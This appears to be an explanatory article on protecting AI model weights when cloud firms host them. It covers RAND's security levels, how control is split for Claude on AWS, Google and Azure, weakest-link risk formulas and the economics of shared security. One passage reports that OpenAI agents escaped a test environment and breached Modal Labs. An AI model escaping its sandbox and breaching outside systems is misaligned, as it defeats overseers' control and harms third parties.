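# AI model security when another firm hosts the model

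## Model weights, cloud hosting and levels of protection

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude mostly run on computers that their developers do not own. The developer, the company that trained the model, rents processors in the data centres of a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google and loads the model onto them. The cloud provider is then the model's host. Many firms store their payroll and customer records in the same way. A model differs because the files are the model itself, they can be very expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model's security therefore depends on the developer, the host and any business partner to whom the developer has given a copy.

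### What a thief takes

The files contain the model's weights. A language model takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them with billions of other numbers, called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. During training, a program runs the model on huge amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The architecture (the order in which the calculations happen) is tiny by comparison, and many engineers have to know it.

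*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the most widely used account of how to protect model weights. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report concentrates on weights because they combine the computing, data and accumulated improvements in method that make a model expensive to develop. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and processors to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. The models and prices are old, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running.

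Customers who use a model through the developer's service send text and get text back, without access to the weights. Someone who wants help with a crime may get it this way, but the developer sees the traffic and can block a request, suspend an account, or retrain the model to refuse similar requests later. The developer can't use any of these controls on a stolen copy running on the thief's own machines.

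Some attacks fall between theft and misuse. In model distillation, an outsider sends many queries and trains a new model to imitate the answers. In model extraction, the outsider tries to work out the weights themselves from the answers. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible extraction is, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrices, of several OpenAI models through ordinary access. Both attacks go through the public interface, so they depend little on who owns the machines behind it.

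Nobody can undo the theft of model weights, because they work without anybody's permission, unlike a stolen bank card, which the bank can cancel. The developer can train a better model, but the stolen one keeps all its abilities, and the thief can copy it at almost no cost. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. RAND also notes that once weights are public, guarding any particular copy has no further value.

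### From training to service

Developers train a model on thousands of processors, which hold the weights in memory and keep updating them. The system periodically saves a snapshot to storage, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Several versions of the model are therefore on disk before it is finished. Researchers then test, study and adapt the trained model, the developer's own staff start using it, and eventually the public gets access. RAND lists training, research, internal use and public service as separate environments in which the weights need protection, along with on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model independently.

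Serving a model to the public requires many copies of its weights. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and one group of processors can handle only so many requests at once, so the developer has to load the same weights onto many groups. It also has reasons to spread them over many data centres, because one site may not have enough spare processors, sites fail, and distant users want quick answers. RAND treats the need for constant availability as one of the basic constraints on security, since a system that must answer requests from the internet at all hours is hard to isolate. The weights' size helps the defender, because frontier models take up terabytes and a transfer that large is slow and comparatively easy to notice.

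Developers lose track of some copies of the weights, such as an old checkpoint left on a server after training or a researcher's temporary duplicate. RAND lists these less secure copies as an attack route and cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through backups outside the main production system. From its second security level upwards, RAND calls for developers either to prevent stray copies or to search for them regularly.

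Encryption can protect model weights in storage and in transit, but protecting them in use is harder. Encryption in storage scrambles the files on disk, so someone who steals the disk gets nothing useful without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving between machines or data centres. Inference, however, is arithmetic on the weights, and a processor cannot multiply encrypted numbers using the methods in ordinary commercial use. The serving machine therefore has to obtain the key, decrypt the weights and keep them readable for as long as the model is running, which for a popular model is day and night.

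Encryption in storage and in transit therefore mainly stops people who do not control the serving machine, and helps much less against someone who does. RAND notes that a physical intruder can install a device or program that waits until a legitimate user unlocks the data and then copies it. A host already has physical access to its own servers. Whether its staff could get at a customer's weights depends on the arrangement, but these two kinds of encryption do not rule it out. RAND's experts hope to protect data in use with confidential computing, which relies on hardware meant to shield data from the machine's operator during processing. In mid-2024, RAND judged that this technology was not yet ready for production.

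### RAND's five security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can likely stop attackers of the third class.

To decide which precautions belong at each level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack and asked its experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Precautions against a method start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Bribing staff scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five classes, so precautions against it start at SL3. Getting a spy hired scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so those precautions start at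 SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists of precautions in discussion with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical additions | Conditions on hosts and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who strike at random | Basic encryption, access logs, multifactor login | An ordinary cloud data centre is acceptable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Stronger encryption, hardware login keys, external security tests | An ordinary cloud data centre still counts as guarded premises; the developer reviews its vendors |
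| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder bulk copying, approval by two people for sensitive changes, an insider-threat programme | Dedicated cloud network and machines; no third-party service with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing | Standard cloud service probably falls short; the developer's hardware needs at least a separate room |
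| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation or tamper-proof modules, armed guards, formal proof that key hardware works correctly | Hardware and software only from the developer or extremely reliable sources |

RAND wrote these levels for developers to apply to themselves, and its view of cloud hosting changes as the levels rise. At SL1 it considers the cloud a benefit, because a small company gets better protection from a large provider than it could build itself. RAND first sets conditions at SL3, where the network must be reserved for sensitive data (its example is Amazon's GovCloud rather than the standard service) and the machines that store weights must not also serve other customers. SL3 also bars third-party services from having access to the weights, yet it requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive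 material, including weights, to have security commensurate with the developer's own. Read literally, these two requirements conflict, since the first forbids access that the second regulates. A cloud provider whose administrators can reach the serving machines seems to fall under the second, and it is hard to see how it satisfies the first. At SL4 RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide the necessary isolation, though "a more boutique service" might.

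The numbers in the lists are also rough. One way to meet the SL3 rule on copying is to let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but to cap the output. RAND suggests a total cap of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Its example of 400 kilobytes an hour comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. That allows 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the same model. Since compressed weights can still perform decently, RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the full size or less, which the 50 accounts could together output in two months. An attacker would have to control all 50 accounts and escape notice, so this would not be easy. RAND describes the benchmarks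 as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to be "at SL3" is comparing itself with a list of recommendations.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A public service at SL5 would need a sealed hardware module that runs the model and can never output the weights, and RAND knew of no such module. It expected developers to need help from the national security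 community to implement all the SL5 measures.

The scale's terms are now in common use, and most of the later work concerns its top end. RAND's own revision of June 2024 kept the five levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes a collaboration of more than 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip providers, to write a technical roadmap and standard for SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It assumes the same kind of attacker as RAND and covers requirements that take years to arrange, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

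In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts rank the most important work still to be done. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, but the overlaps with its business that they list concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private investment, so there is no obvious reason to discount the two hardware items. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart put most frontier labs between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. She presented this as her own estimate because the companies do not publish the information.

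RAND defines each level for a system and addresses its recommendations to one organisation, the developer, but a hosted model involves at least two. The developer may restrict its staff, track down stray copies and guard its keys to SL4, while the host runs the data centres, where the weights are readable in memory, to SL2. The host may also have the stronger security of the two. When the developer and the host meet different levels, it is unclear which level protects the model.

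## Who controls what under each hosting arrangement

A developer and a host can split the work of running a model in several ways, and how exposed the weights are depends on five kinds of control. Physical access lets someone open a server, attach a device to it or take a disk. The control plane is the administrative software a cloud provider uses to create, move, configure and inspect customers' machines, so whoever controls it can reach thousands of servers remotely. Whoever holds the encryption keys decides which machines can read the stored weights. Logs record who did what, and a firm that cannot read them depends on someone else to notice a theft. The power to delete a copy of the weights matters when a contract ends or a developer retires a model.

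### Six ways to divide control

A developer that owns its data centre has all five kinds of control. It hires the guards, runs the administrative software and keeps the logs, so it doesn't have to trust a separate host. Google is in this position with its Gemini models. Ownership is harder for a company that has never run a data centre, because it has to supply the physical security it used to rent. Ownership also protects only the copies that stay in the building. If the developer sells the same model through a cloud provider's own service, that provider has a copy too.

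Most developers rent machines and run their own software on them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes what the developer and the cloud provider each control. The developer gets either a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on part or all of a physical server, or the bare server. It installs its own programs there and controls the software that drives the processors. The cloud provider owns and operates the server, the connections between processors and the network. Other customers' machines may share the same racks and network segments, and in some set-ups the same server. Developers tend to train models in a few closely managed clusters and serve them to the public from many sites, so they have less control over the weights once they are finished and worth stealing than they had during training.

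Smaller AI clouds, of which CoreWeave is probably the best known, rent out processors on terms similar to Amazon's or Microsoft's, and control is formally divided in the same way. But a smaller cloud may lease its building from another company, whose staff can then also reach the servers. The quality of the cloud's control plane and of its barriers between customers has to be tested, because a rental agreement can't establish it.

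A cloud provider can also run the model as its own service. The developer delivers the weights and the software, and the provider's engineers load them, serve the model to customers and keep the logs. A licence can also let the provider use the model for its own purposes. Microsoft, for example, has contractual rights to use OpenAI's models itself, in addition to hosting them for OpenAI. A licensed partner needs a working copy and the keys to it, and the developer can enforce limits on the partner's actions only through the contract.

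Finally, a model can run in an enclave, an environment reserved for a government or for one customer. The US government approves cloud services for its sensitive unclassified data under a programme called FedRAMP, whose top grade is High, and the Defense Department has its own grades, including Impact Levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* directs customers who need these approvals to Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon operates. Google Cloud also advertises FedRAMP High for the Claude service on its platform. The customers with the strictest requirements thus receive Claude in an arrangement that gives Anthropic little direct control over the weights. The approvals are meant to protect the government's data, but they may also help Anthropic, because guards and staff vetting protect everything in the building.

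Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, largely avoids this difficulty. *AWS Sovereign Cloud* (Fröhlich and Söldner) reports that Amazon plans to add its own Nova 2 Lite model and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Anyone can download the open-weight models, and Amazon already owns Nova, so no developer has to entrust secret weights to another firm.

The table compares the six arrangements. The Bedrock entries come from Amazon's documentation. Most of the others follow from how each arrangement works, so a particular contract may change them. "Not public" marks points that the documentation for Claude on the three clouds, described below, does not settle.

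| Arrangement | Physical access | Control plane | Keys to the weights | Logs | Power to delete the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the data centre (Gemini at Google) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer rents machines and runs its own software (Claude Platform on AWS; Claude hosted on Azure) | Cloud provider | Cloud provider; the developer controls the software on its machines | Not public | Developer for the model service; cloud provider for its own administrators | Developer; the provider can also withdraw or wipe machines |
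| Cloud provider runs the model as its service (Bedrock; Google-managed Claude) | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Not public | Cloud provider; on Bedrock the developer has no access | Cloud provider; whether the developer can demand deletion is not public |
| Partner holds a licence to the weights | Partner, or the partner's host | Partner, or its host | Partner needs working keys; details not public | Partner | Partner; any duty to delete depends on the licence |
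| Smaller AI cloud supplies the machines | AI cloud, and the building's owner if it leases | AI cloud | Not public | Developer for the model service; AI cloud for its own administrators | Developer; the AI cloud can also withdraw or wipe machines |
| Government or customer enclave | Customer or an approved provider | Customer or an approved provider | Not public | Customer or an approved provider | Whoever runs the enclave; the developer's rights are not public |

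Even where a developer can delete a copy of its model from rented machines, it has to take the provider's word that no snapshot or backup survives elsewhere.

### Claude on three clouds

Customers can get Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The division of control differs among the three clouds, and even within one of them.

Amazon Bedrock is a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock keeps these models in Model Deployment Accounts, which are administrative containers for machines, storage and permissions. Each developer has one such account in every AWS region where Bedrock is available, and the Bedrock team owns and operates it. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock puts a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in these accounts. The developer has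 no access to the accounts.

Anthropic can't enter the accounts that hold Claude on Bedrock. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, since the developer cannot read their prompts, the model's answers or the logs. But it also means that Anthropic cannot inspect the machines that hold its weights, search the logs for an unusual transfer, or remove a copy by itself. It has to ask AWS to do any of these things, and may have a contractual right to ask.

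An earlier version of the documentation described a slightly different arrangement, in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account" and Bedrock's inference account had permission to call them. A user quotes the passage in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, a thread on AWS's support forum. According to that wording, the developer could at least put files into the account. It is unclear whether AWS later changed the system or only the description.

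Mantle is the newer of Bedrock's two systems for running models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes it as also giving AWS's own staff no way to sign in to the machines. It leaves out the usual remote login tools, so administrators work through automated interfaces. AWS can deploy only signed and verified software. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also produce attestations, which are signed statements from a chip about what the machine is running. If this works as described, neither Anthropic's staff nor AWS's can log in to the serving machines.

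The promise concerns customers' data, however, which AWS defines as information such as prompts and completions. The attestations are the only measure that AWS explicitly links to the weights, and it does not say whether developers can check them themselves. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* but gives no details. AWS still writes and signs the software that runs on Mantle, so Mantle restricts individual employees far more than it restricts AWS as a company.

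The zero-access policy has exceptions even for prompts, because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes it subject to conditions for particular models. Some developers let Bedrock offer a model only if people review how it is used. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon's staff do this review and do not share the content with the developer. So Amazon keeps the records and also looks for misuse, which Anthropic would do on its own service.

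Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which it operates itself. AWS handles login, permissions and billing. Under the rental arrangement, Anthropic runs inference on AWS's infrastructure, although it may do so elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. AWS classes the product as a third-party offering outside its own compliance programmes and audit reports, which do cover Bedrock, the service AWS operates.

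Google Cloud offers the same two options, a "Google managed" and an "Anthropic managed" version of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that inference for the Anthropic-managed version runs on Google's cloud, so Google's staff control the hardware under both versions. Google also operates the service in the Google-managed version, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* gives it control of rate limits, data handling and the date each model retires. These dates can differ from Anthropic's, so a working copy of a model may stay in service at Google after Anthropic has stopped offering the model itself. Google's list still includes Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are missing from the list for Claude Platform on AWS. AWS explains whether Anthropic can enter the environment that holds the weights for Bedrock, but neither Google nor Anthropic does so in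 its pages on the Google-managed service.

Google's version also includes Claude Mythos 5.2, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic offers only to selected customers. Another firm can hold a model's weights even when the developer restricts who may use the model.

On Microsoft Foundry, the equivalent service on Microsoft's cloud Azure, Anthropic is always the operator. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". With the Azure option, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports, inference runs on Azure's processors, so the readable weights are in memory on Microsoft's machines. The other option uses what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure, but that doesn't establish who owns the data center. Anthropic's AWS page, for example, uses "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" for machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon.

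Seven of the 18 Claude models on Foundry are available on Azure's infrastructure. The missing models include all the Fable and Mythos models, which are Anthropic's most capable, and older ones such as Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives no reason for the selection. It may not trust Microsoft's data centres with its best weights, but capacity or the order in which engineers adapted the models could explain the selection equally well.

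### What regional availability shows about where weights are

Cloud providers divide the world into regions, each with one or more data centres, and publish lists of what they sell in each. Outsiders have used these lists to infer where Claude's weights are. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Amazon and Google must have the weights in many data centres because customers can use Claude in many AWS and Google Cloud regions. He drew the same conclusion about Microsoft from the announcement that Claude was coming to Foundry. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied its security standard in every deployment but that he could not discuss particular partners.

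Some kinds of availability show where a model's weights are. Google sells access through three kinds of endpoint, the addresses to which customers send requests. A request to a regional endpoint goes only to the region that the customer names, and a machine cannot answer it without the weights in memory. So if a regional endpoint in Belgium serves Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model's weights are on machines in that region. Anthropic notes, however, that newer models have no regional endpoints. A multi-region endpoint sends requests anywhere in the United States or anywhere in the European Union, so it shows only that the weights are in at least one region within that area. A global endpoint sends requests wherever there is capacity, so it does not show where the weights are.

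Bedrock has an account for each developer in every region. This suggests that models are widely distributed, but it doesn't show that each account holds every Claude model, because an account can exist with little in it.

The conclusion about Microsoft turned out to be weak, because Claude's availability in Foundry was no evidence that Anthropic was renting Microsoft's machines. In April 2026, Sondre (2026) pointed out in a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, that Claude in Foundry was running on Anthropic-hosted infrastructure and not in the Azure region the customer had selected. A reply on Microsoft Learn confirmed that processing took place on external infrastructure managed by the developer. Customers could thus select an Azure region for months without any weights being there. Anthropic may still have been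 renting Microsoft's machines for other purposes.

Microsoft has since made the Azure-hosted option generally available, but customers can only choose between keeping inference within the United States and letting it run anywhere. InfoQ (2026) found no European equivalent and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry for this reason. A European customer with a Foundry deployment therefore has no proof that the weights are in Europe.

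A model's availability in a region also doesn't show how many buildings there hold the weights or how well guarded those buildings are. Habryka took the long lists of regions as a sign that Claude runs in ordinary data centres without the precautions of a government cloud. That is plausible, since providers sell ordinary capacity in those regions, but the lists would look the same if a provider reserved a locked room in each one.

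### Shared responsibility and the supplier of the model

Cloud companies call the division of security work "shared responsibility". In AWS's version for Bedrock, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, and the customer keeps control of its own content and configures the services it uses. AWS advises customers to turn on multifactor login, encrypt their connections and record activity in their accounts.

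The rule that each side looks after the part it can control makes sense for a bank that stores its records in the cloud. The bank is at fault if it leaves a folder open to the public, and the provider is at fault if a burglar carries a disk out of the data centre. The rule also applies when a developer rents machines, because the developer is then the customer and the weights are its content. The developer has to configure its machines properly, and the provider has to guard the building. The rule helps less if the threat comes from the provider's own staff, because no setting available to a customer removes their physical access to the hardware.

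AWS's published rule does not fully cover Bedrock, because Bedrock involves three parties and the rule does not mention the model's developer. The customer in the rule is the company that sends prompts. The weights are not that company's content, and it can do nothing to protect them. The developer owns the weights but cannot enter the account to configure anything, so protecting them falls entirely to AWS. That may be a good outcome, but it has to come from AWS's agreement with the developer.

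Public arguments about the rule also concern customers' data. When Bedrock began to offer models that required it to retain prompts, the security analysts at Securosis accepted in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that configuration is the customer's job, but objected to how AWS had handled the change, complaining that it had given no warning. The available tools also concern customers' data. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers can attach their own encryption keys to the workspace that holds their prompts and files. Anthropic describes in detail who creates these keys, where they must be and who needs permission to use them. It does not describe the keys to the weights in this way, which is understandable in a manual for customers, but means that outsiders know far more about how prompts are protected than about how the model is protected.

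### Hosts that build their own models

Google both develops and hosts Gemini. The engineers who train the model and those who run the data centres work for the same company, so its management can set the same rules for both, read all the logs and order the deletion of any copy. Google still faces threats from its own employees and from attackers who break in. Anthropic has to negotiate for these controls with the firms that host Claude, and for the Google-managed service it has to negotiate with a competitor.

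All three of Claude's cloud hosts also develop their own models. Google develops Gemini. Amazon has a safety framework for the frontier models it develops, and AWS sells them on Bedrock alongside models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Mistral. Microsoft trains its own models and also has rights to OpenAI's.

A rival host is unusually well placed to use stolen weights. A cloud provider already has the processors an ordinary thief would need, and on Bedrock the developer has delivered the inference software along with the weights. The provider also employs researchers who could learn from the model's design without offering the model to the public. The developer's protection depends partly on technical barriers such as Mantle's and partly on the provider's concern for its reputation, which a discovered theft could damage with every company that stores data in its cloud. Habryka takes the danger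 seriously but does not claim that any of the three has tried to steal weights.

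## When the weakest holder decides how safe a model is

Several firms have copies of Claude's weights on their machines, and a thief needs to steal only one copy. If some firms protect their copies less well than others, the model seems to be only as safe as its least protected copy. Habryka applied this weakest-link rule to Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, where he wrote that a company's weight security is "at most as good as" that of its compute providers. The rule depends on three premises, and in some hosting arrangements at least one of them is false.

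### The rule and its formulas

The rule assumes that every holder has a usable copy, meaning software that can run the model and either readable weights or encrypted weights with the key. It also assumes that one theft is enough, which is nearly always true for model weights. Finally, it assumes that the attacker can choose among the holders and can tell roughly which is easiest to steal from.

If all three premises hold, an attacker gets the model whenever it can defeat the least protected holder. In terms of RAND's security levels:

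overall level = min(SL₁, SL₂, …, SLₙ)

If a model's developer is at SL4 and its two hosts are at SL3 and SL2, the model is at SL2. The developer's extra precautions still protect the copies in its own buildings, but an industrial spy, the kind of attacker SL3 should stop, can target the SL2 host instead.

Even the weakest holder's security level may overstate how safe a model is, because three holders at SL2 may protect it less well than one would. RAND's lowest score for a method of attack covers success rates of up to 20 percent per operation. If an attacker has exactly a 20 percent chance against each of three holders, and the outcomes are independent, at least one of the three operations succeeds 49 percent of the time.

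Probabilities show more clearly how much each holder contributes. Let pᵢ be the chance that someone steals the model from holder i within a year. If thieves try every holder, and success at one has no bearing on success at another, the model stays secret only if every holder keeps it. The chance of that is the product of the separate chances, so the risk of losing the model is:

risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

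If a single attacker makes one attempt and picks the softest target, only the largest chance matters:

risk = max(pᵢ)

In an invented example, the developer has a 1 percent risk each year of having the model stolen, and its two hosts have risks of 2 and 5 percent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of the three has the model stolen is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2 percent. The risk of at least one theft is therefore about 7.8 percent.

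| Change | Risk if attempts are independent | Risk if one attacker picks the softest target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Developer halves its own risk | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Worst host halves its risk | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Developer drops the worst host | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Against an attacker who picks the weakest holder, the developer could spend any amount on its own security without changing the result. It should put all its effort into the worst host until that host is no longer the worst. If the attempts on each holder are independent, cutting a holder's risk by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by almost the same amount whichever holder it is. Halving the developer's risk removes only half a point, while halving the worst host's risk removes two and a half. A developer that mainly fears independent attempts should therefore spend where removing a point costs least, which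 may well be on its own security.

Real attackers are usually somewhere in between. An attacker who fails at the weakest host and moves on to the next raises the risk from 5 percent towards 7.8 percent. An attacker who can't tell which holder is weakest and picks at random succeeds only 2.7 percent of the time, and the developer's own precautions then affect the risk again. Both formulas also treat each pᵢ as fixed, although attackers may respond to a developer's new defences by targeting its hosts instead, which would cancel part of the gain.

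### Where the premises fail

A firm counts as a holder under the rule only if it can read the weights it stores. Both formulas therefore exclude a host that keeps an encrypted backup without the key. A host that serves the model is excluded only if confidential computing actually prevents its staff from accessing the decrypted weights.

The rule applies to each model separately. A theft from the Azure machines that serve Claude, for example, would not by itself expose Fable or Mythos. A developer can therefore give its least trusted host only models whose theft would do little harm. Older and smaller models can still be harmful, though, because a small model distilled from a large one may keep much of the large one's skill, and a thief can improve a stolen model with further training.

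Holders don't always fail independently either. Two clouds may use the same chips or login software, so a single flaw can expose both. Suppose the risks in the invented example already include a 1 percent yearly chance of theft through a flaw that all three firms share. The combined risk is then 6.0 percent instead of 7.8, because some of the thefts happen together. If only the developer repairs the flaw, the risk stays at 6.0 percent, since both hosts are still exposed. If all three firms repair it, the risk falls to 5.0 percent.

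A failure can also spread from a host to its customer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given an access key to Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from storage that the two companies shared. Some of the data contained credentials that let the attacker into more of Cursor's systems. The shared storage held records of coding sessions, but an exposed key to stored model weights would have let the attacker copy them in the same way.

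Sometimes the host is better defended than the developer, as RAND expects when a small company rents from a large cloud. Such a host adds little risk. If the developer's own risk is 1 percent, a host with a risk of 0.1 percent raises the total to about 1.1 percent. But the host can't reduce the developer's 1 percent, because the developer still has its own copy.

Deleting that copy would not be enough if the developer's engineers can still reach the hosted copies. They log in to the rented machines to install software and move weights, and a thief with their credentials can do the same. Let d be the chance that a thief obtains credentials that reach every copy, and h the chance that a host's own defences fail. If the two are independent, the risk at that host is 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h). Even if the host's defences are perfect, so that h is zero, the risk is still d. Using several excellent hosts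 doesn't lower d, because the same credentials give access to all of them.

Researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant studied criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI models at the companies' expense. The criminals most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). They wanted to use the models, not steal the weights, but a cloud provider would have the same difficulty detecting a weight thief, since an intruder with a valid credential looks much like its owner.

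A weakness in a customer's software can have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment breached Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a security gap in code that a customer was running on Modal's machines, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. Modal has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is true, a more secure host would not have protected that customer.

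Amazon Bedrock limits this danger, because stolen Anthropic credentials should not give access to accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. But a thief could still use them to try to steal Anthropic's own copies of the model.

### Why a holder may spend too little

Each holder's risk depends partly on what it spends. Protection of a shared model is what economists call a public good among its holders, because all of them benefit from it whoever pays. In the textbook case contributions add up, so each party has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined a different case, in which everyone gets only the smallest amount that anyone contributes:

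X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

His example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody.

Hirshleifer found that the minimum rule makes underspending milder than in the textbook case. A resident who skimps on his dyke floods his own land too, so he can't rely on his neighbours' work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. The minimum rule alone therefore does not explain why a host would neglect a model.

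Differences in what the parties stand to lose explain more. In a correction to an earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) notes that each party has a maximum it will contribute, however much the others do. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models the consequences for computer systems. A party that values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort x expects to gain P·v − c·x, where P is the probability that the system works. When P depends on the smallest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the others, so the party with the lowest ratio of v to c sets the level of effort for everyone.

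The gap can be large. In another invented example, effort x leaves a failure probability of e^(−x), each unit of effort costs a firm 1, and a theft would cost the developer 100 and the host 20. Each firm adds effort until a little more would cost more than it saves, which here happens when the failure probability equals 1 divided by the firm's loss. The developer would choose 1 percent and the host 5 percent, so the system ends up at 5 percent. A single owner with both firms' losses and costs would choose 2 divided by 120, or about 1.7 percent.

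Going from 5 to 1.7 percent would make the developer better off by 2.2 and the host worse off by 0.4. If the developer paid the host 1 for the extra work, both would gain. But the developer would want proof that the host had done the work, which would be hard to get on a service like Bedrock.

Even firms with equal stakes can end up with too little security. If each expects the other to do nothing, it makes sense to do nothing too, and Varian's model has a range of stable outcomes between zero and the level that the less motivated firm prefers. He shows that the firms reach the best of these outcomes if one moves first and the other can see what it did. Developers and hosts that don't share their security arrangements with each other lose some of this advantage. Adding more hosts makes security worse when their costs differ, because the host with the highest costs sets the level, and a larger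 group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the theory, because a resident who wants more protection can build a dyke around all of his land, including the border with his neighbour. The neighbour's low dyke then no longer matters to him. On a square island split between two people, this takes 50% more dyke than guarding only his coast. A developer does much the same when it keeps its best model off outside machines, or pays for hardware that hides the weights from the host. It still depends on its own defences, but less on the host's spending.

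Varian's weakest-link case is similar to assuming that the attacker always finds the softest target. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give each party a separate chance of causing the loss, which is closer to the formula for independent attempts. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening can stop a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. They assume that a second bomb adds nothing to the damage. The same is roughly true of a second theft of a model, because the model is no longer secret after the first.

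Their numerical example has two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20 percent chance of a loss from its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that screens has an expected cost of 285 (185 for screening and 100 for the risk from transferred bags), while one that doesn't has an expected cost of 280, so it is better off not screening. Either both airlines screen or neither does, and they can be stuck at an expected cost of 280 each although both would prefer 185.

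The other airline's neglect matters because it sometimes means the plane would be lost anyway, which makes the airline's own screening a waste. If p is the chance of a loss from the airline's own bags, q is the chance of a loss from the other airline's, L is the loss and c is the cost of screening, then both outcomes are stable when pL(1 − q) < c < pL. In the example, c must be between 180 and 200.

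The effect is stronger in a computer network, where one unprotected machine can expose all the others. In a network of n machines, an owner of one machine who expects no one else to invest finds protection worthwhile only if its cost c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the airline figures, the most the owner would pay falls from 180 with one unprotected neighbour to about 77 with nine, and approaches zero as the network grows.

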